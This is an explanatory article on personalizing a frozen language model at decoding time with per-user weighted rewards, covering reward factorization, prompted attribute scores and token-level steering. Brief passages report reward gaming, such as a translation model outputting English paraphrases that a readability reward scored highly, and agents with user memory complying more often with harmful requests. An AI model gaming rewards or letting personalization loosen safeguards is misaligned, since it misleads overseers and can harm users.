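# Personalizing a frozen language model at decoding time with inferred preference weights

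## A frozen model, several rewards and one user's weights

Decoding-time personalization fits a language model's answers to one person without retraining the model. The model is frozen, meaning that its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same for everybody. Each user has their own short list of numbers, called preference weights. A separate scoring function, or reward dimension, measures each quality of an answer, such as brevity or warmth, and the matching weight sets how much that quality counts for that user. The weighted scores then shift the model's output toward what the user likes.

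Training a model on one person's feedback typically takes thousands of judgements, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). Somebody then has to store and run a separate model for that person. A handful of weights takes up almost no space, and a few answers from the user may be enough to estimate them. Describing the user in the prompt also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats prompting and reward-guided decoding as separate families of methods.

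### From probabilities to rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, which doesn't measure whether a particular reader will like it.

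For that, developers train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. People are bad at putting numbers on answers and much better at picking the better of two, so the training data usually consist of pairwise choices. The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as the logistic function of the difference in reward:

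P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice contributes a penalty of log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. The penalty is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher, and it keeps growing the further the rejected answer scores above the chosen one.

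### What a shared reward model averages away

The usual practice is to pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model to all of them. This shared model does well where people agree, but it still gives each answer a single score where they disagree, because its input doesn't identify who made which choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and the shared model scores the two answers about equally, which helps neither user.

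Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward free to take any value for each answer, the fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count. This score, taken from a voting rule, is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 55% of people rank a formal answer first, a neutral one second and a rambling one last, while the other 45% rank neutral first, rambling second and formal last. A majority prefers the formal answer to the neutral one. But against a random alternative the formal answer wins 55% of the time and the neutral one 72.5%, so the shared reward ranks the neutral answer first. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint about the Borda rule, that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people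 love and others reject.

Pairwise choices also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on these users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they needed to work out how to pay for college.

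These cases are hypothetical, but people do disagree about what they want from a language model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how important various qualities are in a model. Average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. The average rating for reflecting the person's own values was 54, and answers spread across the scale (a standard deviation of 26). A shared reward is reasonable for factuality but works poorly where people disagree this much.

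### One user's reward as a weighted sum

Reward factorization keeps the qualities apart. Instead of a single score, each answer gets a reward vector, with one entry per reward dimension. The dimensions are the same for everyone, and a user's own reward is their sum after multiplying each by that user's weight:

reward for user u = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

Shenfeld and colleagues put this sum into the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a set of weights into a prediction about the user's choices.

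For example, a user asks what to do about a sore knee, and each answer gets a score for brevity and a score for warmth. Answer A is a two-line instruction to rest it and scores (2, 0). Answer B gives the same advice at more length and with some sympathy, and scores (0.5, 1). A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) cares mostly about brevity. For this user, A is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and B is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The gap is 1, so the user prefers A with a probability of 73%. If the weights were (0.2, 0.8) instead, A would be worth 0.4 and B would be worth 0.9. The gap would be 0.5 in B's favour, so the user would prefer B with a probability of 62%.

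In a training set with equal numbers of choices from these two users, A would win about 55% of the time. A shared reward model trained on this data would score A roughly 0.2 higher than the other answer and select A for both users.

The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Doubling the first user's weights to (1.6, 0.4) doesn't change the ranking of the answers, but it raises the chance of choosing A from 73% to 88%. Larger weights therefore describe a user who chooses the higher-ranked answer more consistently. Lee and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues allow any real numbers, including negative ones, which can express a dislike.

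The weighted sum rests on the strong assumption that each person has one fixed trade-off between brevity and warmth, whatever the subject. Xie and colleagues stress that the same person may want different things in different situations. Someone who wants brevity about train times and warmth about a bereavement needs more than one set of weights, unless the reward dimensions depend on the kind of question.

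### The distribution to aim for

Knowing which answers a user likes does not yet produce one. The highest-scoring string of text under a reward model may well be gibberish that happens to exploit a flaw in it, so decoding has to stay close to what the frozen model would write anyway. The usual target multiplies the two considerations together:

target probability of an answer ∝ frozen model's probability × exp(β × weighted reward)

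The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all possible answers makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the guidance strength. In logarithms, the formula adds β times the weighted reward to the frozen model's log-probability. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is the exact solution to maximizing the expected weighted reward minus a penalty, proportional to 1/β, for departing from the frozen model. Many papers instead divide the reward by a constant they also call β, so a β of 0.5 in those papers is a guidance strength of 2.

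In the sore knee example, suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the frozen model is three times as likely to write B. At a guidance strength of 0, every user gets A 25% of the time. For the user who values brevity, a strength of 1 raises that to 48% and a strength of 2 to 71%. For the user who values warmth, a strength of 2 lowers it to 11%. But at higher strengths, small errors in the reward also change these probabilities a lot.

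Nobody can compute the total over all possible answers, so practical methods approximate the target. The simplest, best-of-N, samples N complete answers from the frozen model, scores each with the user's reward, and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N favors high-reward answers more strongly, much as a larger guidance strength does, but the method must generate N answers to return one, and it can only return an answer that the frozen model happened to sample. The alternative is to steer token by token, which requires a token-level reward that scores each possible next token given the text so far.

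*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested how much selecting among samples can achieve without changing the model's parameters. The paper sampled answers from a frozen 7-billion-parameter model on nine datasets in which the target user had written a reference text. An idealized selector that could see the reference picked the sample with the most wording in common with it, and the match kept improving as the number of samples, N, grew. With the best of four general-purpose reward models as the selector, improvement levelled off almost at once. Ma and colleagues conclude that the frozen model already writes well-matched answers and that the difficulty lies in finding them. The reward models' early plateau is more informative than the idealized selector's improvement, part of which is expected because the best score rises with more samples whatever the score measures.

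### History

Researchers combined weighted rewards by training models before they did so with a frozen one. In 2023, MODPO trained a language model on several objectives at once and needed a new round of training for each new mix. Personalized soups, from the same year, and the closely related rewarded soups trained one model per reward, then merged the models' parameters in the proportions a user wanted. Guided decoding followed in late 2023 and 2024. Controlled Decoding used a separate scorer to steer a frozen model as it wrote an answer, and ARGS adjusted the next-token probabilities with a reward. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) then made the token-level reward depend on a preference that the user states.

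Those methods mostly took the reward dimensions and the user's preferences as given. In 2025 Shenfeld and colleagues estimated both from people's choices, and work since then has focused on per-user weights. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps the weighted sum and learns a starting point for adapting the weights to each new user.

### Real people and simulated users

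The experiments' main source of real people's choices is PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in November and December 2023. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider. The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, and the participant rated two more answers at every turn. Researchers turn the ratings into pairwise choices by pairing a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

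PRISM has limits that matter for personalization. All participants wrote in English, and the sample leans toward White, Western and educated people. The models date from 2023 and were told to stay within 50 words, which leaves little room for answers to differ in length or depth. Above all, there is little data per person. Lee and colleagues count 5.7 conversations on average, and in their experiments a new user supplied about ten pairs for estimating weights and nine for testing them. Participants also chose their own prompts, so different people hardly ever judged the same pair of answers. To get such overlap, Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model add 50 synthetic judgements per prompt, which means that PRISM results can rest largely on simulated choices.

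Simulated users can supply as many choices as an experiment needs. Some are language models playing a role. For the Attributes dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues created 84 such users by giving each one two traits drawn from seven opposing pairs, such as verbose and concise. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates each user with a randomly weighted sum of scores from ten existing reward models, and uses it to judge eight answers per prompt. These users disagree far more than role-played ones. The most popular answer won a majority on only about half the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when a reward model scored answers on behalf of 500 written personas. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users represent human behaviour faithfully.

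Simulated users built from weighted rewards also have exactly the structure that reward factorization assumes. Success with them shows that a method can recover weights that exist, but not whether real people have such weights. Simulated users are easier to predict than real people. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a shared reward model with no personalization predicted 90% of choices by the most varied PersonalLLM users and 60% of choices by people in PRISM.

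In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared role-played users with real ones. They brought back 530 PRISM participants to talk with four models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o play each participant in a parallel experiment. Over the whole group, the simulated rankings of the four models tracked the human ones almost perfectly. The simulator was much less accurate for individuals. It identified a participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time when shown that person's actual conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings, taken in the same session, agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulated users of this kind can show which model a population likes best, but they are weak evidence about whether a method has learned one person's preferences.

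Personalizing a frozen model with preference weights takes five steps:

1. Choose the reward dimensions, by naming them or by learning them from data.
2. Steer the frozen model with a weighted sum of those rewards.
3. Obtain the user's weights from a statement, from past choices or from new questions.
4. Check that the weights still describe the user later on.
5. Check that the user gets better answers.

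## Choosing what the rewards measure

A developer can obtain reward dimensions by training a reward model for a named objective, by prompting a language model to score a named attribute, or by learning the dimensions from many users' choices. A trained reward model can measure its objective precisely, but each one needs its own data. With prompting, adding an attribute takes one sentence. Learned dimensions can capture differences between people that nobody thought to name, but someone then has to work out what each dimension measures.

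### Named objectives with trained rewards

The usual objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness and sometimes humour. People compare pairs of answers on each quality separately, and the developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward to their choices for each. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on one objective generally did best on tests of that objective, and that a model trained on both did not consistently match them, which is a reason to keep the objectives separate. However, the helpfulness model did better on harmlessness tests where the right response was to answer rather than refuse, so a reward called "harmlessness" can partly measure readiness to refuse.

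Other names can be misleading in the same way, because people who judge one quality also respond to others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects earlier findings that raters think assertive answers are more factual than they are, and that they prefer answers that agree with their own views. Reward models trained to imitate human judgements favour longer answers. A user who puts a high weight on "factuality" may get answers that are merely assertive.

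The main practical drawback is that adding an objective requires extra resources. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for deriving rewards from prompts instead.

### Attributes scored by prompting

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, score an attribute without training anything. A language model computes the log-probability of the same answer twice, once under a plain system prompt and once under a prompt that names the attribute. The reward is the difference:

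reward for "emotional" = log P(answer, given "You are an emotional AI assistant") − log P(answer, given "You are an AI assistant")

Suppose a sympathetic answer has a log-probability of −43 under the plain prompt and −40 under the emotional one. Its reward is 3, meaning the emotional prompt makes it about 20 times as probable. A matter-of-fact answer has log-probabilities of −29 and −30 under the same two prompts, so its reward is −1. The matter-of-fact answer is far more probable under both prompts, but the subtraction cancels that out and leaves only the effect of the added word.

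Log-probabilities add up token by token, so the same subtraction also gives a token-level reward with no extra computation. The scoring model can be smaller than the frozen model. For example, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did the scoring for one with 8 billion.

Drift starts with 41 attributes, such as "concise", "formal", "utilitarian" and "eco-friendly". It estimates a weight for each from the user's past choices, then keeps the seven weights largest in magnitude for decoding. Using all 41 would be slow, because each attribute needs its own pass through the scoring model at every token.

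Kim and colleagues compared these prompted attributes with five trained ones from HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models to score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The prompted attributes predicted users' choices better, even when Drift used only five of them. The test covered ten personas played by GPT-4 and six PRISM participants, so the evidence from real people is limited. Drift could pick its attributes from a large pool, while HelpSteer2's five were fixed. The result suggests that having many attributes to choose from helps, but it doesn't show that a prompted score is as accurate as a trained one for the same quality.

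A prompted score for "emotional" measures how the scoring model writes when told to be emotional, which may not match what a user means by the word. Kim and colleagues say they did not examine this thoroughly, and they expect decoding will rarely use unreliable attributes. That is plausible for an attribute whose score is mostly noise. But if the "emotional" score also rises with length, a user who likes long answers will get a high weight for emotion, and decoding will add emotion the user didn't ask for.

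Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, show how much the measurement of a concept can depend on the model that interprets its name. They gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting answers for six concepts. For each concept, they computed the direction that separated the two kinds of answer inside a reward model. Directions from the two writers had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, meaning the repetition directions were partly opposed even though both sets of text illustrated the concept correctly.

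A long list of attribute names may also cover few distinct qualities. Eldagla and colleagues found that their library of eleven concepts spanned only about three and a half independent directions, and that "safety" and "values" were almost the same direction. Drift's list probably has overlaps too, such as "emotional" and "empathetic". When two attributes nearly coincide, a user's choices can't show which one should get the weight.

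Another way to score by prompting is to ask a model to compare answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to judge which of two answers better fitted a description, for 24 features and 15,000 comparisons. This works for analysing past choices or ranking finished answers. Drift's subtraction is better suited to steering generation because it scores a next token directly.

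### Dimensions learned from many users' choices

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, needs no list of names. It starts from a matrix with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first answer and 0 if the user preferred the second. If everyone's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared dimensions, a few patterns should explain most of the matrix. PReF finds them in three steps:

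1. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into patterns ordered by how much they explain, gives a first guess. Each pattern supplies one number per user (a weight) and one number per pair (a gap in reward).
2. A small language model learns to reproduce those gaps from the text, so that it can also score answers outside the matrix.
3. Training then adjusts this model and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. A penalty on the squared size of the weights keeps them from growing without limit.

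The first guess matters because the last step multiplies two unknowns, the weights and the rewards. Training can settle on many poor combinations of them, depending on where it starts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models on the same data with different random seeds. When they replaced the decomposition with a random start, performance varied much more from seed to seed, especially for new users. Removing the penalty also made performance less stable.

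They also varied the number of dimensions on PRISM, with 40 answers from each new user. Performance improved up to about six dimensions, but little after that. The strength of successive patterns in the matrix levelled off at a similar point, which suggests a quick way to choose the number before training. More dimensions can describe a user more finely but need more answers from that user, so the best number might be higher if each user gave more answers.

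To find out what the dimensions measured, Shenfeld and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers along each main direction and asked GPT-4 to name the difference. On the Attributes dataset, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These closely resemble traits the researchers had given their simulated users. Which dimensions the method would find in real people remains an open question.

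PReF can't easily answer that with existing data, because it needs several users to judge the same pair. If only one person judges each pair, a choice of the shorter answer could mean that this person likes brevity or that the answer is better. To fill this gap in PRISM, GPT-4o played the participants, based on their profiles, and produced synthetic judgements. A language model also rewrote one answer in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant. The resulting 110,000 judgements fill about 3% of the matrix. The levelling off at six dimensions therefore describes how GPT-4o's versions of the participants differ, and real participants may differ in more ways or fewer.

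*LoRe* (2025) also learns shared dimensions and gives each new user a small set of weights. It builds the dimensions on an existing reward model's internal representation of each answer, which lets it relate answers that different people judged. Eldagla and colleagues reran its public code and found that it had formatted rejected answers as bracketed lists and left chosen answers as plain text. The learned dimensions had all converged on this difference, because training picks up whatever separates chosen from rejected answers, whether or not it has anything to do with preference. Correcting the formatting cut accuracy on new choices from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from.

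Eldagla and colleagues then fitted their own version, which splits each user's weights into a part shared by all users and a personal part. They fitted it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. In both datasets, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions of new choices. The Community Alignment users had a median of 225 pairs each, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation for that result. The same method worked on simulated users with strongly opposed tastes, where a user's own weights predicted choices 40 percentage points better than another user's. It might still miss weaker preferences, or preferences that this reward model's representation doesn't capture. For now, these results are a serious reason to doubt that learned dimensions describe how real individuals differ.

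### Why a learned weight means nothing on its own

Even when learned dimensions predict choices well, the individual weights are arbitrary. The sore knee example shows why. Its dimensions were brevity and warmth, but the sum and the difference of those two scores would serve just as well:

| | Brevity, warmth | Brevity + warmth, brevity − warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of answer A | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
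| Scores of answer B | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Weights of the user who values brevity | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Weights of the user who values warmth | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, −0.3 |

With either set of dimensions, the user who values brevity gives A 1.6 and B 0.6, and the user who values warmth gives A 0.4 and B 0.9. In the left column the two users have opposite priorities, while in the right column they agree exactly on one dimension and disagree on the other. Because every prediction is the same under both descriptions, no amount of choice data can show which is correct.

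This holds for any invertible matrix R, meaning any linear transformation that can be undone:

weights × rewards = (weights × R⁻¹) × (R × rewards)

The simplest ambiguity is one of scale, since doubling every warmth score and halving every warmth weight leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that, with a single dimension, reversing the sign of both a reward and everyone's weight on it also leaves them unchanged, so a dislike of warmth is the same as a liking for coldness. With more dimensions, the rewards and weights can also be rotated together. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) similarly proves that, in its own setting, choices determine the sum of the objectives, but with three or more objectives the part on which they conflict can still be rotated or reflected.

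PReF's penalty discourages extreme weights, but it is the same for every rotated version of the weight vector, because rotation doesn't change the vector's length. A weight of 0.6 on "dimension 3" therefore can't be compared with the same weight from another training run. Predicted choices and gaps in total reward don't depend on R, so they can be compared across runs.

LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which rules out many alternatives, including the right-hand column of the table. But this also prevents one dimension from representing both a liking and a dislike. On simulated users with opposed tastes, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe with one dimension predicted 51% of choices, about as well as guessing, while their own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second dimension to reach similar accuracy.

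A developer who wants dimensions that people can read needs an extra rule for choosing one description of how users differ. Eldagla and colleagues take the main directions in which users differ and apply varimax, a standard rotation that favours a few large entries over many middling ones. The resulting dimensions are easier to label, but the choice of description comes from the rule rather than from users' behaviour.

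### Equal weights and unequal influence

Named dimensions avoid the rotation problem because the name fixes what each score is supposed to measure, but they still have a problem of scale. Suppose new scorers rate the sore knee answers for brevity from 0 to 10 and for warmth from 0 to 1. Answer A gets 7 for brevity and 0.1 for warmth, and answer B gets 5 and 0.9. A user says both qualities matter equally, so each weight is 0.5. A's total is 3.55 and B's is 2.95, so A wins even though it is only somewhat briefer and B is much warmer.

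The usual remedy is to divide each score by its standard deviation, which measures how much the score typically varies between answers. If the standard deviation is 2 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, A's lead on brevity becomes 1 and B's lead on warmth becomes 4. With weights of 0.5 each, B now wins by 1.5.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) analysed this effect when a training method called GRPO uses the sum of several rewards. By their formula, if two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. Rescaling the rewards to the same standard deviation before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

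They also trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Without rescaling, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model returned an English paraphrase instead of a Japanese translation, and the readability reward scored it at 0.99. With rescaling, both scores rose slightly, and an AI judge preferred the translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% without rescaling. A frozen model can't learn to do this, but best-of-N adds up the same kind of scores, so its selection will favour whichever reward varies most.

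Rescaling the rewards doesn't guarantee that the weights have the intended effect. *GDPO* (2026) reports that a model in training often maximizes the easiest objective regardless of the weights. Making the easy reward conditional on the harder one made the model's behaviour reflect changes in the weights more faithfully. Rescaling can also amplify noise. If nearly all of the frozen model's answers are equally factual, dividing their factuality scores by the tiny spread between them turns small scoring errors into large differences.

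Fitting weights to a user's choices partly corrects for differences in scale, since a score with a tenth of the spread needs ten times the weight to have the same influence. A large fitted weight may therefore reflect a small spread, so the weight multiplied by the spread is a better guide to how much the quality matters to the user. A penalty on large weights, like PReF's, limits the influence of scores with a small spread unless the developer rescales them first.

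### Harmlessness as a weight or a limit

Harmlessness is often one of the dimensions the user weights, and sometimes this is reasonable. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes two versions of a model that received a sexually explicit request. The version trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused outright. The version with a weight of 0.5 also declined to write anything explicit but offered a romantic scene. People can reasonably differ about which response is better.

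In a weighted sum, enough of one quality makes up for a lack of any other. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0 on both. With weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, the dangerous answer totals −2.2 and ranks below the refusal. With weights of 0.5 each, it totals 0.5 and ranks above the refusal.

The alternative is to maximize the user's reward while keeping expected harm below a fixed threshold. Safe RLHF, a training method from 2023, does this with separate models for reward and harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model stays below the threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model frozen and balances reward against harm at decoding time.

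A Lagrangian method still includes harm in the sum as a penalty, but the threshold, not the user, determines the penalty's size. A penalty that is large enough for one user's weights may be too small for another's, so a personalized system would have to recalculate it or set it high for everyone. A limit on average harm also allows an occasional very harmful answer if the others are harmless, which is a reason to check individual answers too. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains the output. Kim and colleagues recommend screening finished answers and blocking harmful attributes before decoding begins. Drift's own list of attributes includes "sycophant" and an assistant that enjoys conspiracy theories, so a user's past choices could in principle increase the weight on either.

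Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three levels for setting limits on personalization. Law rules out severe harms, such as incitement to genocide, for every user. Within the law, each organization sets its own bounds, so one developer might allow jokes that another forbids. Users can adjust the rest, including style and reading level. An earlier version of the proposal, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), states that a lower level can never override a higher one. Applied to reward dimensions, this means that users set the weights for brevity and warmth, severe harms stay outside the weighted sum, and the organization may let users adjust some weights only within a range.

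Later work objects that a single limit for everyone is too loose for some people and too strict for others. *SafeCRS* (2026) points out that some users need more protection, for example from horror film recommendations, because of their age, culture or past trauma. *Palette* (2026) also allows for requests that break the general rules but are legitimate for a user's profession. A fixed limit also reflects moral judgements. *Positive Alignment* (2026) observes that a model that refuses to explain bomb-making may still help to optimize a factory farm, and that few people notice the moral judgement this reflects.

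These objections justify different limits for different users, but not inferring those limits from users' choices. Repeatedly picking the riskier answer doesn't show that someone is a toxicologist, so a looser limit should depend on authorization. The choices are also unreliable evidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined ratings of ordinary and safety-related questions in PRISM and another dataset, and found that the typical rater was often inconsistent across similar prompts. A mistaken weight is more serious for harmlessness than for warmth, because it could produce a dangerous answer rather than an annoying one. Even harmless personal data can weaken safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories of harm, agents with a memory of the user complied with harmful requests more often than agents without one.

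Letting users ask for more caution than the default is less risky, but a reward that favours refusal will also make the model refuse some harmless requests.

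## Steering each token with weighted rewards

Once a developer has chosen the reward dimensions and knows a user's weights, token-level steering uses those weights to adjust the frozen model's next-token probabilities at each step of generation.

### The rule for one token

Every possible next token gets a score:

score = frozen model's log-probability + β × (w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ)

Each r is a token-level reward and β is the guidance strength. Writing one token takes five steps:

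1. The frozen model computes a log-probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. Each reward dimension scores the same tokens, given the prompt and the text so far.
3. The decoder multiplies the rewards by the user's weights, adds them up, multiplies the sum by β and adds the result to the log-probabilities.
4. It turns the scores back into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total.
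5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose the frozen model is choosing between three opening words for its answer to the question about the sore knee. "You" is neutral, "Rest" leads straight to the instruction, and "Sorry" leads to sympathy first.

| | "You" | "Rest" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Brevity reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |
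| Warmth reward | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Weights (0.8, 0.2), strength 1 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Weights (0.2, 0.8), strength 1 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Weights (0.8, 0.2), strength 2 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

For the user who values brevity, the weighted reward of "Rest" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. At strength 1, this multiplies the word's probability by e^0.6, or about 1.82, raising it from 0.30 to 0.55. "Sorry" has a weighted reward of −0.6 and falls from 0.20 to 0.11, while "You" stays at 0.50. The three new values add up to 1.16, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table.

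Each chosen token also affects the ones after it, because the frozen model continues from the steered text. After "Sorry", for example, it will probably write "to hear that" without further steering.

### Drift's version

Drift, the method of Kim and colleagues, puts its prompted rewards into the target distribution. Each reward is a difference between two log-probabilities from a small scoring model. Exponentiating a difference of logarithms gives a ratio, so the weights become powers:

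probability of a token ∝ frozen model's probability × product over attributes of (small model's probability with the attribute ÷ small model's probability without it)^(β × weight)

Taking logarithms turns this back into the steering rule. Suppose the small model gives "Sorry" a probability of 10% under the plain prompt and 30% under the "empathetic" prompt, a ratio of 3. With a weight of 0.5 and a strength of 2, the ratio is raised to the power 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the decoder triples the frozen model's probability of "Sorry" before renormalizing.

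The method is approximate because it renormalizes after every token instead of once over all possible answers. It also combines the two models' probabilities token by token, so both models must split text into tokens with the same tokenizer.

Kim and colleagues used a guidance strength of 2 and estimated each user's weights from 100 choices made by GPT-4 playing a persona. They then compared the steered answers with the frozen model's ordinary ones. Drift's answers won 61% to 63% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the judge. Best-of-10 won 52% to 54%, and ARGS, which also steers token by token, won 50% or 51%.

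This is weak evidence that token-level steering beats best-of-N. The best-of-10 and ARGS baselines used a reward model trained on the same 100 choices, and reward models trained on so little data predicted fewer than 60% of new choices correctly. Drift used much better rewards. Running best-of-10 with Drift's rewards would have separated the effect of token-level steering from the effect of better rewards, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

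### Rewards for unfinished text

Most reward models learn from finished answers, but steering each token requires them to score unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that such a model can give unfinished text any score, because its training compares only complete answers. In the extreme case, the model gives a reward of zero until the last token, then the correct reward. It would rank finished answers perfectly, but steering with it would change only the last token. A practical sign of this failure is a reward that works well in best-of-N but has little effect, or does harm, when it steers tokens.

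Their remedy is to cut off both answers in each training pair at every length and assume the beginning of the preferred answer is better than that of the rejected one. This is often false for a single pair, since the answers may start equally well. With enough data, though, the reward comes to reflect how likely each beginning is to lead to a preferred answer. On three datasets, steering with this reward worked better than ARGS and Controlled Decoding and about as well as training the language model itself.

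Scoring every candidate token separately is also slow. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) describes a reward model that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass and learns to give the best continuation the highest score.

Steering with accurate token-level rewards can still miss rewards that come later. Suppose two opening words are equally likely and have the same reward, but the first always leads to a phrase with reward 2 and the second to a phrase with reward 0. At strength 1, the target distribution starts with the first word 88% of the time. The steering rule picks each word half the time, because the difference in reward comes later. Drift has this weakness too. Rashid and colleagues proved a related result, that steering with their own reward doesn't reproduce any single target distribution over whole answers.

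A value function instead estimates the reward the finished answer will get if the frozen model writes the rest, so it would score the two words 2 and 0 and recover the 88%. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) trains one value function per objective to predict the final reward from each partial answer. Each new reward dimension then requires training another value function, which Drift avoids.

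### Compared with best-of-N and search

Search over partial answers falls between token-level steering and best-of-N. Son and colleagues sample several candidate blocks of text from the frozen model, keep the block with the highest value and continue from there. This is a form of token-level steering when each block is one token long and best-of-N when each is a full answer.

| | Token-level steering | Search over blocks | Best-of-N |
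|---|---|---|---|
| Work per token of the answer | One pass of the frozen model, plus the rewards | One pass per candidate, plus a score for each block | N passes, plus a score for each finished answer |
| Extra memory | Reward models and their running state | Scorer and several candidate blocks | Scorer and up to N answers at once |
| Access to the frozen model | Probabilities of all candidate tokens | Ability to continue from a chosen text | Finished text only |
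| Possible movement from the frozen model | No fixed limit | Limit grows with the number of blocks | Limit grows slowly with N |

Drift with seven attributes needs eight passes of the small model per token, one for each attribute and one for the plain prompt. If the computation in a pass is proportional to the model's size, eight passes of a 1-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one pass of the 8-billion-parameter frozen model. Drift therefore roughly doubles the computation, while best-of-10 multiplies it by at least ten. But best-of-N can generate its samples in parallel, and it works with a commercial model that returns only text.

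KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a method moves from the frozen model. It is the average, over the method's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the method was to write each answer than the frozen model was. For best-of-N, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists an upper limit of log N − 1 + 1/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) needed 405 samples to reach 5.

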